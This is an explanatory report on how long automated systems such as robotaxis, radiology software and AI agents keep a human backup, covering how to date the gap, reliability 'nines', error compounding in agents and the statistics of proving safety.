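# From supervised to unsupervised operation: how long automated systems keep a human backup

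## What supervised and unsupervised operation mean, and how the gap is dated

An automated system is supervised when a person is there to take over or correct its work, and unsupervised when it does the job alone. A self-driving car may have a safety driver at the wheel, and a translator may correct a program's draft of a contract before the client reads it. Supervised systems can be useful for years before anyone removes the human backup. This report is about how long that backup stays.

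In supervised operation, the system does the task while a person checks every output or watches, ready to intervene. In unsupervised operation, the system's output takes effect without anyone checking it first or watching it live. The gap is the time from useful supervised operation to unsupervised operation of the same task.

The gap matters partly because a human backup can cost as much as the worker the machine was meant to replace. Commercial drones were a clear case in 2021. Colin Guinn, a former head of the drone maker DJI's North American business, estimated in Tech Brew's *What we get wrong about machines taking our jobs, part 2* that on 90% of commercial flights, the pilot just loaded a flight plan, pressed a button and watched. With few exceptions, US rules at the time required each drone to have its own pilot, within sight of it. Guinn called the pilot the biggest expense.

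### What the human backup does

"Human backup" covers three different jobs. In output review, a person approves each result before it takes effect, as when a radiologist signs a report that software drafted or an engineer approves a pull request (a proposed change to a software project). In live monitoring, a person watches the system work and can take over at once. Driving needs live monitoring because steering commands take effect too quickly for a person to approve each one first. In on-call help, a person acts only when the system sends a request, often remotely and for many machines.

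A system becomes unsupervised when output review and live monitoring have both ended, though on-call help may well continue. The robotaxi company Waymo runs its service this way, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). In February 2026 it had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for roughly 43 cars. The agents do not watch any car continuously. When a car's software cannot resolve a situation, it sends a request for information to an agent, who replies with advice that the software can use or discard.

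A car that receives remote guidance can still be unsupervised, because how often a system needs help is a separate matter from whether anyone is watching it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argued that cars which often need guidance still rely heavily on people, whatever their makers call them. The objection has some force, because the guidance affects what happens on the road. The paper cites a finding by US accident investigators that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. A single date cannot record both supervision and the amount of help, so this report discusses the amount of help under coverage, below.

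Companies may use "unsupervised" more loosely than this report, which treats the gap as open while anyone still has the job of watching, even from outside the vehicle. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reported that Tesla's robotaxis had passed a million unsupervised miles, meaning miles with no safety monitor inside the car. This does not rule out remote monitoring. According to Tech Brew, people monitored Waymo's driverless vans in Arizona remotely in 2021, and technicians often followed in chase cars.

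The popular phrases "human in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are too coarse for this purpose. "On the loop" describes anyone who can intervene but need not, so it covers both a person who watches one machine all day and a person who waits for calls from forty machines.

### How this compares with the SAE driving levels

SAE International, an engineering body that sets many of the vehicle industry's standards, publishes the established scale for cars, *J3016* (2021). The scale sorts driving features by who does the driving in real time (steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to it) and who handles the fallback, which is the response when something fails or the car leaves the conditions its makers designed it for.

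At Level 0 the human does all the driving. A Level 1 feature either steers or controls the speed. A Level 2 feature does both, but the driver must watch the road and supervise the whole time. At Level 3 the system does all the driving within its limits, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system also handles the fallback itself, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder and stopping, so nobody has to be ready to take over. A Level 5 system can drive anywhere at any time, except in conditions that a human driver couldn't handle either.

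At Level 2, the driver does the live monitoring. At Level 3, the person in reserve does not have to watch and so provides a form of on-call help. However, that person must be fit to drive and normally sits in the driver's seat, and the car may keep driving itself for only several seconds after asking that person to take over. A Level 3 trip meets the definition of unsupervised operation but still requires someone to be present, so any date based on Level 3 needs a note saying this.

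The type of remote help a car receives can also decide its level. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, gave an example in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). A double-parked vehicle blocks a car's lane, and the car can only pass by crossing a double yellow line. The car is Level 3 if a person in the operations centre steers it round with a joystick, but Level 4 if that person sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself. Tesla told Markey's office that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

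Other bodies define the remote human's role differently, so a label such as "Level 4" or "fully automated" does not specify which human jobs remain. The British standards body BSI (2023) excludes driving, fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention from its definition of remote assistance. The French transport directorate DGITM (2024) quotes European Union rules under which a vehicle can count as "fully automated" even if a remote operator may intervene, provided the operator does not drive it. ISO (2025), the international standards organisation, lists remote monitoring, remote assistance and, under very limited conditions, remote driving as support functions for certain Level 4 vehicles on predefined routes.

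The SAE levels also cannot be used to date the gap, because a manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do. SAE International states that a Level 4 test car remains Level 4 while a test driver supervises it and intervenes when necessary. The same car, with the same software, can therefore be Level 4 both with and without a supervising driver.

This report dates the gap by the job the operator actually assigns on the day, so a safety driver who looks at a phone still counts as a safety driver, as does a reviewer who approves everything unread as a reviewer. Similarly, SAE International holds that a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still responsible for taking over. Inattentive backups are a real problem, but outsiders can seldom observe attention, while they can often find out when a company stopped assigning people to check or watch.

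### Choosing the start and end dates

Three events could mark the start of a gap:

- The first demonstration, when the system does the task in front of witnesses, often on a route or a sample that its makers picked.
- The first supervised use in real work, when the output begins to serve someone who needs it, with a person checking or watching.
- The first paid supervised service, when customers pay for the result.

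A silent trial, in which the system runs on real cases but its output affects nothing, does not count as the start of operation, even if it produces good evidence.

Three events could also mark the end:

- The first unsupervised case, which may be a single trip or a single report.
- The first unsupervised service open to the public, meaning ordinary customers or patients and not staff, invited testers or volunteers in a study. For work inside a company, the equivalent is routine use outside a pilot.
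- Unsupervised handling of most of the volume, meaning more than half of the cases.

Pairing any start with any end gives nine possible gaps for one technology, and they can differ widely. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, about eleven years after its first test drives in 2009 but less than two years after its first paid rides in late 2018.

The end date of supervised operation can also depend on the definition. For Tesla in Austin, Texas, the date of the company's announcement and the date when most of the fleet ran unsupervised are more than half a year apart. Elon Musk announced in January 2026 that the robotaxis there were running without safety monitors in the car. In August, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported only that full driverless operation now appeared to be happening. The Chinese technology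 site IT之家, in *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026), put the interval at seven months, based on two weeks of data from a website that tracks the fleet.

The main measure is the time from the first supervised use in real work to the first unsupervised service open to the public, because these two dates fit the definition of the gap most closely. Demonstrations and first unsupervised cases are easier to find, but a company can stage either for publicity. Payment is a clear marker, but many systems are used only inside the firm that built them and never have a paying customer. The date when most of the volume becomes unsupervised probably matters most to workers and budgets, but it depends heavily on how fast a company buys machines or enters new markets, which has little to do with whether the backup was still necessary.

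Operators sometimes reinstate the human backup, for example after an accident. In those cases, this report keeps the original end date and lists the reversal and its date beside it.

### Operating domain and coverage

The date when vehicles stopped needing drivers depends on where they run, and it differs between enclosed tracks and city streets. SAE International points out that Level 4 vehicles on enclosed courses, such as airport shuttles, have existed for many decades, because barriers keep everything else off the track. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the intergovernmental International Transport Forum, dates the first automated subway projects to the 1960s and lists the degree of control over the surroundings among the factors that limit how far a vehicle can be automated.

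The operating domain is the set of places, conditions or kinds of case in which the system is allowed to work. SAE International holds that an accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 needs both its level and its domain. An accurate description of a gap needs both too, and the domain must be the same at the start and end of the gap. If a company tests with safety drivers across a whole state and then removes them in one suburb, the gap for that suburb runs from the start of supervised work there to the removal of the drivers. The gap for the rest of the state is still open.

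Coverage is the share of all cases that the system handles with no human involved. Suppose a hospital lets software release 200 of every 1,000 chest scans without a radiologist's review. The software acts alone on scans it rates as clear and passes the rest to people, an arrangement known as selective autonomy. Coverage is 20% of all chest scans, but 100% of chest scans that the software rates as clear. Both figures are correct, and the second will tend to be the one featured in a press release, so the domain and the coverage need to be given together, with the denominator spelled out.

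Coverage is often hard to find. Waymo's 70 agents, on duty around the clock, work about 11,800 hours a week, and the company gives more than 400,000 rides a week, so agents spend less than two minutes per ride on average. That limits the average amount of help per ride, but not the share of rides that needed help. Markey's office asked seven US companies how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say. Outsiders therefore don't know the strict coverage for these fleets, and the best available substitute is the share of trips with nobody assigned to watch.

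### Gaps that are still open

A task that people have supervised for twenty years, and still supervise, has a gap of at least twenty years. Statisticians call such an observation censored, meaning that the gap had not ended when it was last checked. Leaving out tasks that have no end date pulls the average gap down, because tasks with long gaps are the most likely to still be supervised.

In an invented example of five tasks, the gap has closed for three, after 4, 8 and 12 years, and remains open for two, after 6 and 20 years. The mean and median of the three closed gaps are both 8 years.

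The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool in medical survival studies, counts each open case for as long as it has been observed. At each time *t* when a gap closes, it multiplies the share of gaps still open by (1 − *d*/*n*), where *n* is the number of gaps open and under observation just before *t*, and *d* is the number that close at *t*. At year 4, one of five gaps closes, and the share falls to 0.80. By year 8, the task with only 6 years of history is no longer counted, so one of three closes and the share falls to 0.80 × 2/3, or 0.53. At year 12, one of two closes, and the share falls to 0.27. This is the first time the share is below half, so the estimated median gap is 12 years, 50% longer than the figure from closed gaps alone.

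The method assumes that tasks with short histories are not inherently quicker or slower than the others. That is doubtful for automation, where most of the recent tasks are software. A task that first became useful under supervision in 2023 cannot have a closed gap of more than four years by December 2026. Some tasks may also keep their backup forever, in which case there is no mean gap, although there can still be a median. With only a handful of technologies to compare, no estimator will give a precise answer. Recording a gap that is still open after 20 years as "more than 20 years", rather than leaving it blank, at least avoids the worst of the error.

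### The comparison table

| Task | Operating domain | First demonstration | First supervised use in real work | First paid supervised service | First unsupervised case | First unsupervised service open to the public | Most of the volume unsupervised | Coverage | Human help that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts | | | | | | | | | |
| Trains | | | | | | | | | |
| Driving | | | | | | | | | |
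| Radiology | | | | | | | | | |
| Machine translation | | | | | | | | | |
| Warehouse transport | | | | | | | | | |
| Warehouse picking | | | | | | | | | |
| Code agents | | | | | | | | | |

Each row describes one task in one operating domain, so a task with two quite different domains needs two rows. The main gap is the time between "first supervised use in real work" and "first unsupervised service open to the public". The other date columns show how much the gap changes if a different start or end event is used. "Open" in an end column means that the event had not happened by December 2026, so the gap is longer than the time from the start to that date. "Unknown" means that the event may have happened but nobody has published a date. Each coverage figure needs a year and a denominator. Ranking tasks by years alone would be misleading, because it would put a system with a short gap and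 5% coverage ahead of one with a long gap and 95% coverage.

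## Why each further cut in the failure rate takes time

A system that gets 90% of cases right can be useful if someone checks its work. Without that check, it would get one case in ten wrong, which few customers would accept. Its developers therefore have to lower the failure rate before anyone can remove the human backup, and the time this takes depends on how far the rate must fall and how fast it falls.

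### The march of nines

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 90% success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Each further nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, called getting from a demo to a product a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He thinks every nine takes the same amount of work, and a demo that succeeds 90% of the time has only the first. In his roughly five years at Tesla, the team got through "maybe three nines or two nines", with more to go. Around 2014, before he joined Tesla, he had taken a faultless ride in a Waymo car and thought self-driving was very close.

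The essay *Humans are very reliable agents* similarly estimates that each additional nine of reliability takes another unit of engineering effort. On the website The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly argued that doing more of what worked before won't raise a computer service from 99.9% to 99.99% uptime, which takes new layers of redundancy, new monitoring and even a new company organisation.

These are practitioners' rules of thumb, and none comes with a record of the hours or money spent on each nine. Even if each nine takes the same amount of work, it takes the same amount of time only if the team's size and tools stay about the same.

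### A formula for the years left

If the nines do arrive at a steady pace, the remaining wait is easy to calculate:

years left = log₁₀(current failure rate ÷ required failure rate) ÷ nines gained per year

Going from 90% to 99.99% success means cutting failures a thousandfold, from 10% to 0.01%, which adds three nines. At Karpathy's pace of two or three nines in five years, or 0.4 to 0.6 nines a year, that takes 5 to 7.5 years. The table shows the wait for other targets, all starting from 90%, and includes a column for a pace twice as fast as the top of Karpathy's range.

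| Required success rate | Nines still needed | Years at 0.4 nines a year | Years at 0.6 | Years at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 99.9% | 2 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 99.99% | 3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 99.999% | 4 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 3.3 |

A mistake about the current failure rate changes the estimated wait only slightly. If the true rate is 20% instead of 10%, the wait grows by six to nine months at Karpathy's pace. A requirement ten times stricter adds 1.7 to 2.5 years. An error in the pace of improvement matters most, because halving the pace doubles the wait, and the pace is usually the input people know least about.

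The car's and the human driver's failure rates must also be for the same kind of failure and in the same unit. American drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is eight nines per mile. *Humans are very reliable agents* assumes 100 decisions per mile, which gives the same drivers one fatal error per 10 billion decisions, or ten nines. Comparing a car's rate per mile with a human's rate per decision would overstate the gap by two nines, or 3.3 to 5 years at Karpathy's pace.

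### Why the work might stay constant

Karpathy talks about "pockets of behavior that need patching". Developers find and fix the common failures early. The failures that remain are rare and varied, so fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

Failures take longer to find as they become rarer. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases a day and its engineers want 50 failures to study. Collecting them takes about 5 days at 99% success, 50 days at 99.9%, and 500 days at 99.99%.

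Each extra nine of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) makes failures ten times rarer. At a constant rate of testing, finding them should therefore take ten times as long as for the previous nine. The work per nine can stay constant only if developers see about ten times as many cases each time, for instance through a bigger fleet, simulation or a deliberate search for hard cases, and if the number of separate faults behind each nine stays roughly the same. Neither condition is guaranteed. Progress should slow if a company stops expanding its testing or if its rare faults turn out to be far more numerous than its common ones.

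### What measured failure curves show

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, the occasions when the safety driver takes over from the software. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) cites Banerjee and colleagues' finding that disengagements per mile fell over three years as test mileage grew, though the rate still missed the manufacturers' targets.

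Disengagements are a poor measure of failure. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that their rate can fall simply because drivers come to trust the car. The lowest rate for any manufacturer in California in 2019 was 76 disengagements per million miles, while American cars had an estimated 4.7 crashes per million miles in 2018. Putting those two numbers into the formula gives a wait of only two to three years, but that estimate means little because it treats disengagements as if they were crashes.

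A statistical model fitted to past failures can also miss a sudden change. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) fitted such models to 51 months of Waymo data containing 528 disengagements. If a software update makes the car much worse, a model of this kind cannot show the change until the next failure occurs.

The data are cleaner for AI agents, which carry out multi-step computer tasks. The research organisation METR measures an agent's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. In METR's original trend, the horizon doubled every seven months. *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, explained the pattern with a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. On this model, the failure rate halves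 whenever the horizon doubles, so each nine takes about two years. That is 0.5 nines a year, in the middle of Karpathy's range for driving, though the match may well be a coincidence.

One later result raises that figure and another lowers it. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, which on Ord's model is 0.84 nines a year. Then Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), largely dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate after an analysis by Gus Hamilton showed that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. On Hamilton's curve, doubling the horizon cuts failures on short tasks by a factor of only about 1.5. That lowers the pace to around 0.5 nines a year with the 131-day doubling time, or 0.3 with the original one.

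None of this evidence covers the high success rates that matter most. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons for 50% and 80% success, but not for 99%, which would require many more tasks, all very short. Cutting failures from 50% to 20% is 0.4 of a nine, where a full nine is a tenfold cut, and the measured range stops short of the first nine, 90% success. METR expects a similar trend at higher reliability. Ord is less confident, because two curves that fit the data about equally well differ twentyfold on the length of task that agents can do with 99% success.

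### What would break the rule

A new method could remove many types of failure at once. Patel raised this possibility with Karpathy, arguing that self-driving teams spent years on basic perception, whereas today's general models already have some understanding of a person waving down traffic. Karpathy was not fully convinced, and people still disagree about whether agents will take as long as self-driving cars have. Willison (2026), a software developer, dates an "inflection point" for coding agents to November 2025. But this is a user's impression, and a modest fall in failures can feel like a jump if it makes a tool reliable enough to be worth using.

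There is firmer evidence that some nines are cheap. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system asks for each move separately and keeps sampling answers until one is ahead by *k* votes. It also throws out responses with signs of trouble, such as a badly formatted answer. If each sample is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

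1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)^*k*)

When *p* is 99%, each extra vote in the required lead adds about two nines. A lead of four takes about four samples per move and leaves roughly a 1% chance of any error in the whole million-move solution. Each nine still takes a constant amount of work, as in Karpathy's rule, but that work is seconds of computing instead of years of engineering.

The voting method needs small steps on which the right answer is also the most likely one, and much real work isn't like that. Voting doesn't help on tasks that the model always gets wrong. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

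### How errors compound over many steps

If a system gets each of a task's *n* steps right with probability *p*, and errors are independent and nobody corrects them, it completes the whole task with probability *p*^*n*. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) calculates that with 95% success per step, a 20-step task succeeds only 36% of the time.

| Success rate per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
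|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | almost never |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

When failures are rare, an *n*-step task is about *n* times as likely to fail as a single step. Each step of a 100-step task therefore needs two more nines of reliability than a single-step task with the same overall target. At Karpathy's pace, adding them would take another 3.3 to 5 years, so the same system could be ready to work alone on short jobs long before it is ready for long ones.

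The share of runs that succeed can be higher than *p*^*n*. Suppose one run in twenty goes wrong at every step and the other nineteen are perfect. The system gets 95% of its steps right and 95% of its runs succeed, whereas *p*^*n* gives 36% for a 20-step run. Alenezi's claim that *p*^*n* is an upper bound in practice, because errors can cascade, is therefore too strong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, treat the formula only as a baseline, since errors that depend on each other can raise or lower the true figure and an agent may recover from a mistake.

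### What error recovery changes

Wang and colleagues illustrate the value of recovery with a simple model. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If the agent never repairs errors, about 10% of runs have not failed after 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of repairing an error at each step, the figure is about 60%. The inputs are invented, but the model shows how much an agent can gain from repairing errors, even if it makes mistakes just as often.

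Real agents often fail to recover from a mistake. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and one wrong step made the next 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. A writer for the technology publisher O'Reilly had the same problem with a simulated card game, which had a pass rate of 37% in early runs. If the model miscounted the player's total on the third card, every later decision in the hand used the wrong total.

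Recovery from mistakes seems to depend heavily on feedback. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered anyway, because their environment gave them rich feedback. Computer-use agents noticed more of their mistakes but stayed stuck. Agents may also ignore evidence of an error. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

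More capable models are not automatically good at noticing errors and recovering from them. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested agents on office-style workflows of 60 or more steps across several applications. Between the weakest and strongest agents, the success rate from a clean start rose from 5.1% to 85.0%, but the rate of noticing errors unprompted rose by only 17.5 percentage points. The strongest agents still failed to recover from more than 76% of the failures.

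A separate checker can reduce failures without retraining the agent. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to locate mistakes and used it to choose the best of several attempts at each task. This raised success on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 81.8% to 90.2%, a gain of about a quarter of a nine. On the software benchmark SWE-bench, success rose only from 75.6% to 78.0%.

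### Reliability and average accuracy

Two agents can have the same average success rate and differ greatly in how safely anyone could leave them alone. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set out to measure the difference with twelve metrics in four groups:

- Consistency: does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task?
- Robustness: does it still succeed when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user rephrases the request?
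- Predictability: does its stated confidence match its results?
- Safety: how often does it break rules, and how much harm follows?

The consistency score separates reliability from accuracy. For each task, it equals (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the others gets a perfect score of 1. An agent with a 60% chance of solving each task has the same average accuracy but scores 0.04.

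Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, a set of 165 research and web-browsing tasks, and on 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, while the overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents coped well with broken tools, but some had trouble with reworded requests. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at telling which of their answers were wrong. They also broke fewer rules. The overall score leaves out rule-breaking because an average could hide a rare disaster.

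This result does not mean that the march of nines has stalled. An agent that fails every task every time would get full marks for consistency, so the reliability score can't be used as the failure rate in the formula. The score is more relevant to selective autonomy, which can work even for an agent with poor average accuracy, as long as it fails on a fixed and recognisable set of cases. The evidence also comes from only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each.

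Rabanser and colleagues anticipate the objection that a capable enough model would also be reliable. They agree that a model that never fails would be reliable, but current agents are far from that point.

They also argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. When a person approves each output, a bad suggestion is mostly an annoyance. Without that person, the agent acts on the bad suggestion, so one that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a good assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

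The formula gives a rough estimate of how long a system takes to replace its human reviewer, which is longer when the reviewer catches more errors. Suppose a system makes errors in 1% of cases and the reviewer catches nine out of ten of them, so customers see errors in 0.1% of cases. To remove the reviewer without making the service worse, the developers must cut the system's own error rate to 0.1%. That is one more nine, which takes 1.7 to 2.5 years at Karpathy's pace. If the reviewer catches 99 out of 100 errors, the developers need two more nines, which take 3.3 to 5 years.

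## How much evidence it takes to remove the human

A system may fail rarely enough to work alone before its developers have the evidence to show it, and gathering that evidence takes more time.

### The rule of three

The simplest evidence is a run of trials without a failure. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

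(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The bound is about 1% after 300 trials without a failure and 0.1% after 3,000, so showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many trials.

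Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to fellow surgeons, some of whom claimed no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon with 100 such operations and no deaths can only rule out a death rate above about 3%.

A system that only just meets the requirement will usually fail a test that allows no failures. If its true failure rate is exactly 1%, it has a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. The chance rises to 22% if the failure rate is 0.5%, and to 74% if it is 0.1%. Developers therefore need either a system much better than the requirement or a longer test that allows some failures. With one failure in *n* trials, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7 ÷ *n*.

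### How many miles a self-driving car needs

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of American road traffic, which killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. They would have to cover 275 million miles without killing anyone. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years. Google's test fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles since 2009. A single death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

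The required test distance depends on the benchmark and the confidence level. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, put the 2024 death rate at 1.20 per 100 million miles, which lowers the required distance to 250 million miles. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components. At that level, 64 million miles would be enough, but half of all cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass the test.

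Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes far more driving. Suppose its true death rate is 20% lower. Over a billion miles, human drivers would cause about 11 deaths and the car about 9, but chance alone can easily move either figure by three. The expected difference grows in proportion to the miles, while the random variation grows only with their square root, so the difference eventually becomes large compared with the variation. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an 80% chance of detecting the improvement requires 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the 100 cars. By then, the expected totals are 124 deaths for human drivers and 99 for the car. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

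More frequent events give answers much sooner:

| What the cars must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Rate no worse than human, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate 20% better than human | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Waymo's driverless cars had covered 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to company figures in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026). That was enough to test for a 20% improvement in injuries or crashes, but not for even the easier test on deaths.

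Minor crashes are only a rough guide to deaths, because automated cars and human drivers may crash in different ways. Leaving the road, hitting a fixed object or rolling over accounts for 27% of fatal collisions in the United States. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports no such events for Waymo's cars in Phoenix. Human drivers have about 170 reported crashes for every death, and there is no reason to expect the same ratio from software.

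Other evidence can reduce the road miles needed. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), the RAND study led some researchers to combine road miles with earlier evidence through "conservative Bayesian inference". An assessor states a few modest prior beliefs about the failure rate, and the method calculates the lowest confidence consistent with them. But *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* concludes that the other evidence must justify very strong prior beliefs to reduce the miles. One possible source of such evidence is a separate safety subsystem, simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods.

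### Trials per day

The same calculation works for any task. To show that software misses a finding in no more than 1 scan in 1,000, a hospital needs about 3,000 scans without a miss. To show that a warehouse robot fails on no more than 1 pick in a million, its operator needs about 3 million picks without a failure. How long that takes depends on the number of trials per day. The table below uses RAND's assumptions for cars and invented daily volumes for the other tasks.

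| Requirement | Clean trials needed | Trials per day | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 60,000 (100 cars) | 12.5 years |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 6 million (10,000 cars) | 46 days |
| 1 missed finding in 1,000 scans | 3,000 scans | 200 (one hospital) | 15 days |
| 1 failed pick in a million | 3 million picks | 10,000 (one robot) | 300 days |
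| 1 failed pick in a million | 3 million picks | 1 million (100 robots) | 3 days |
| 1.09 errors per 100 million requests | 275 million requests | 50 million (a large online service) | 5.5 days |

The online service in the last row can gather as much evidence in less than a week as 100 cars gather in 12.5 years. A fleet of 10,000 cars would close most of the difference, but few companies would build one before knowing whether they could remove the drivers. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) called widespread deployment the true test of safety and warned that overly strict standards might prevent that deployment.

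The table's figures for the fast tasks are optimistic for several reasons. The trials have to be independent and typical of the real work, so a million picks of the same bottle are weak evidence of how a robot will perform in a warehouse with 50,000 products. Someone also has to check whether each trial succeeded. A dropped item is obvious, but a missed tumour may not be discovered for months unless a second radiologist reads the scan. And if only one scan in ten contains a finding, 3,000 scans give the software just 300 chances to miss one. A hospital that wants to show that the software misses no more than 1 in 1,000 *abnormal* scans therefore needs 30,000 scans, or 150 days at the assumed rate.

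### What supervised running hides

Most early evidence comes from supervised operation, in which the human backup may prevent the failures that developers want to count. If a safety driver brakes and there is no crash, the car might have crashed without the driver, or it might have stopped by itself. Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary. Someone has to estimate what would have happened if the driver had not braked (a counterfactual estimate).

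Schwall and colleagues, all at Waymo, describe how the company made these estimates for its 2019 driving in Phoenix:

1. Load the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from just before the driver took over into a simulator.
2. Run the software version that was on the car at the time, and let it drive for the next few seconds.
3. Check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded path of another road user.
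4. If it does, replace that recorded path with a model of how a person would have braked or swerved in response to the simulated car.
5. If the two still touch, estimate the severity from the speed and angle of impact.

Over 99.9% of the takeovers led to no simulated contact. Even so, Waymo counted more simulated contacts (29) than actual ones (18) in 6.1 million miles with safety drivers and 65,000 without. Five of the eight most severe, in which an airbag did or would have gone off, happened only in simulation. Counting only actual collisions would have left out most of the evidence about how the car behaves on its own.

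The estimates depend on the accuracy of the models used to produce them. Waymo's model of other drivers gave a single response to each situation, whereas real drivers differ in attention and reaction time. Schwall and colleagues call the results "informative, but not definitive".

The quality of the records also limits what anyone can conclude. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned move or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. They found that when logs record a failure but not its type, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to be cautious.

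Output review makes the problem easier, because the system finishes its work before the person changes it. A hospital can store the software's draft report and compare it with the radiologist's final version. But a correction may reflect only the reviewer's taste, and an error the reviewer missed counts as a success.

### Silent trials

A silent trial removes the reviewer's influence by hiding the system's output from the people doing the work. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that reads ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys and predicts which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. From August to December 2020, doctors at a Toronto children's hospital treated patients as usual while a separate team recorded the model's predictions. The researchers later compared the predictions with the decisions to operate.

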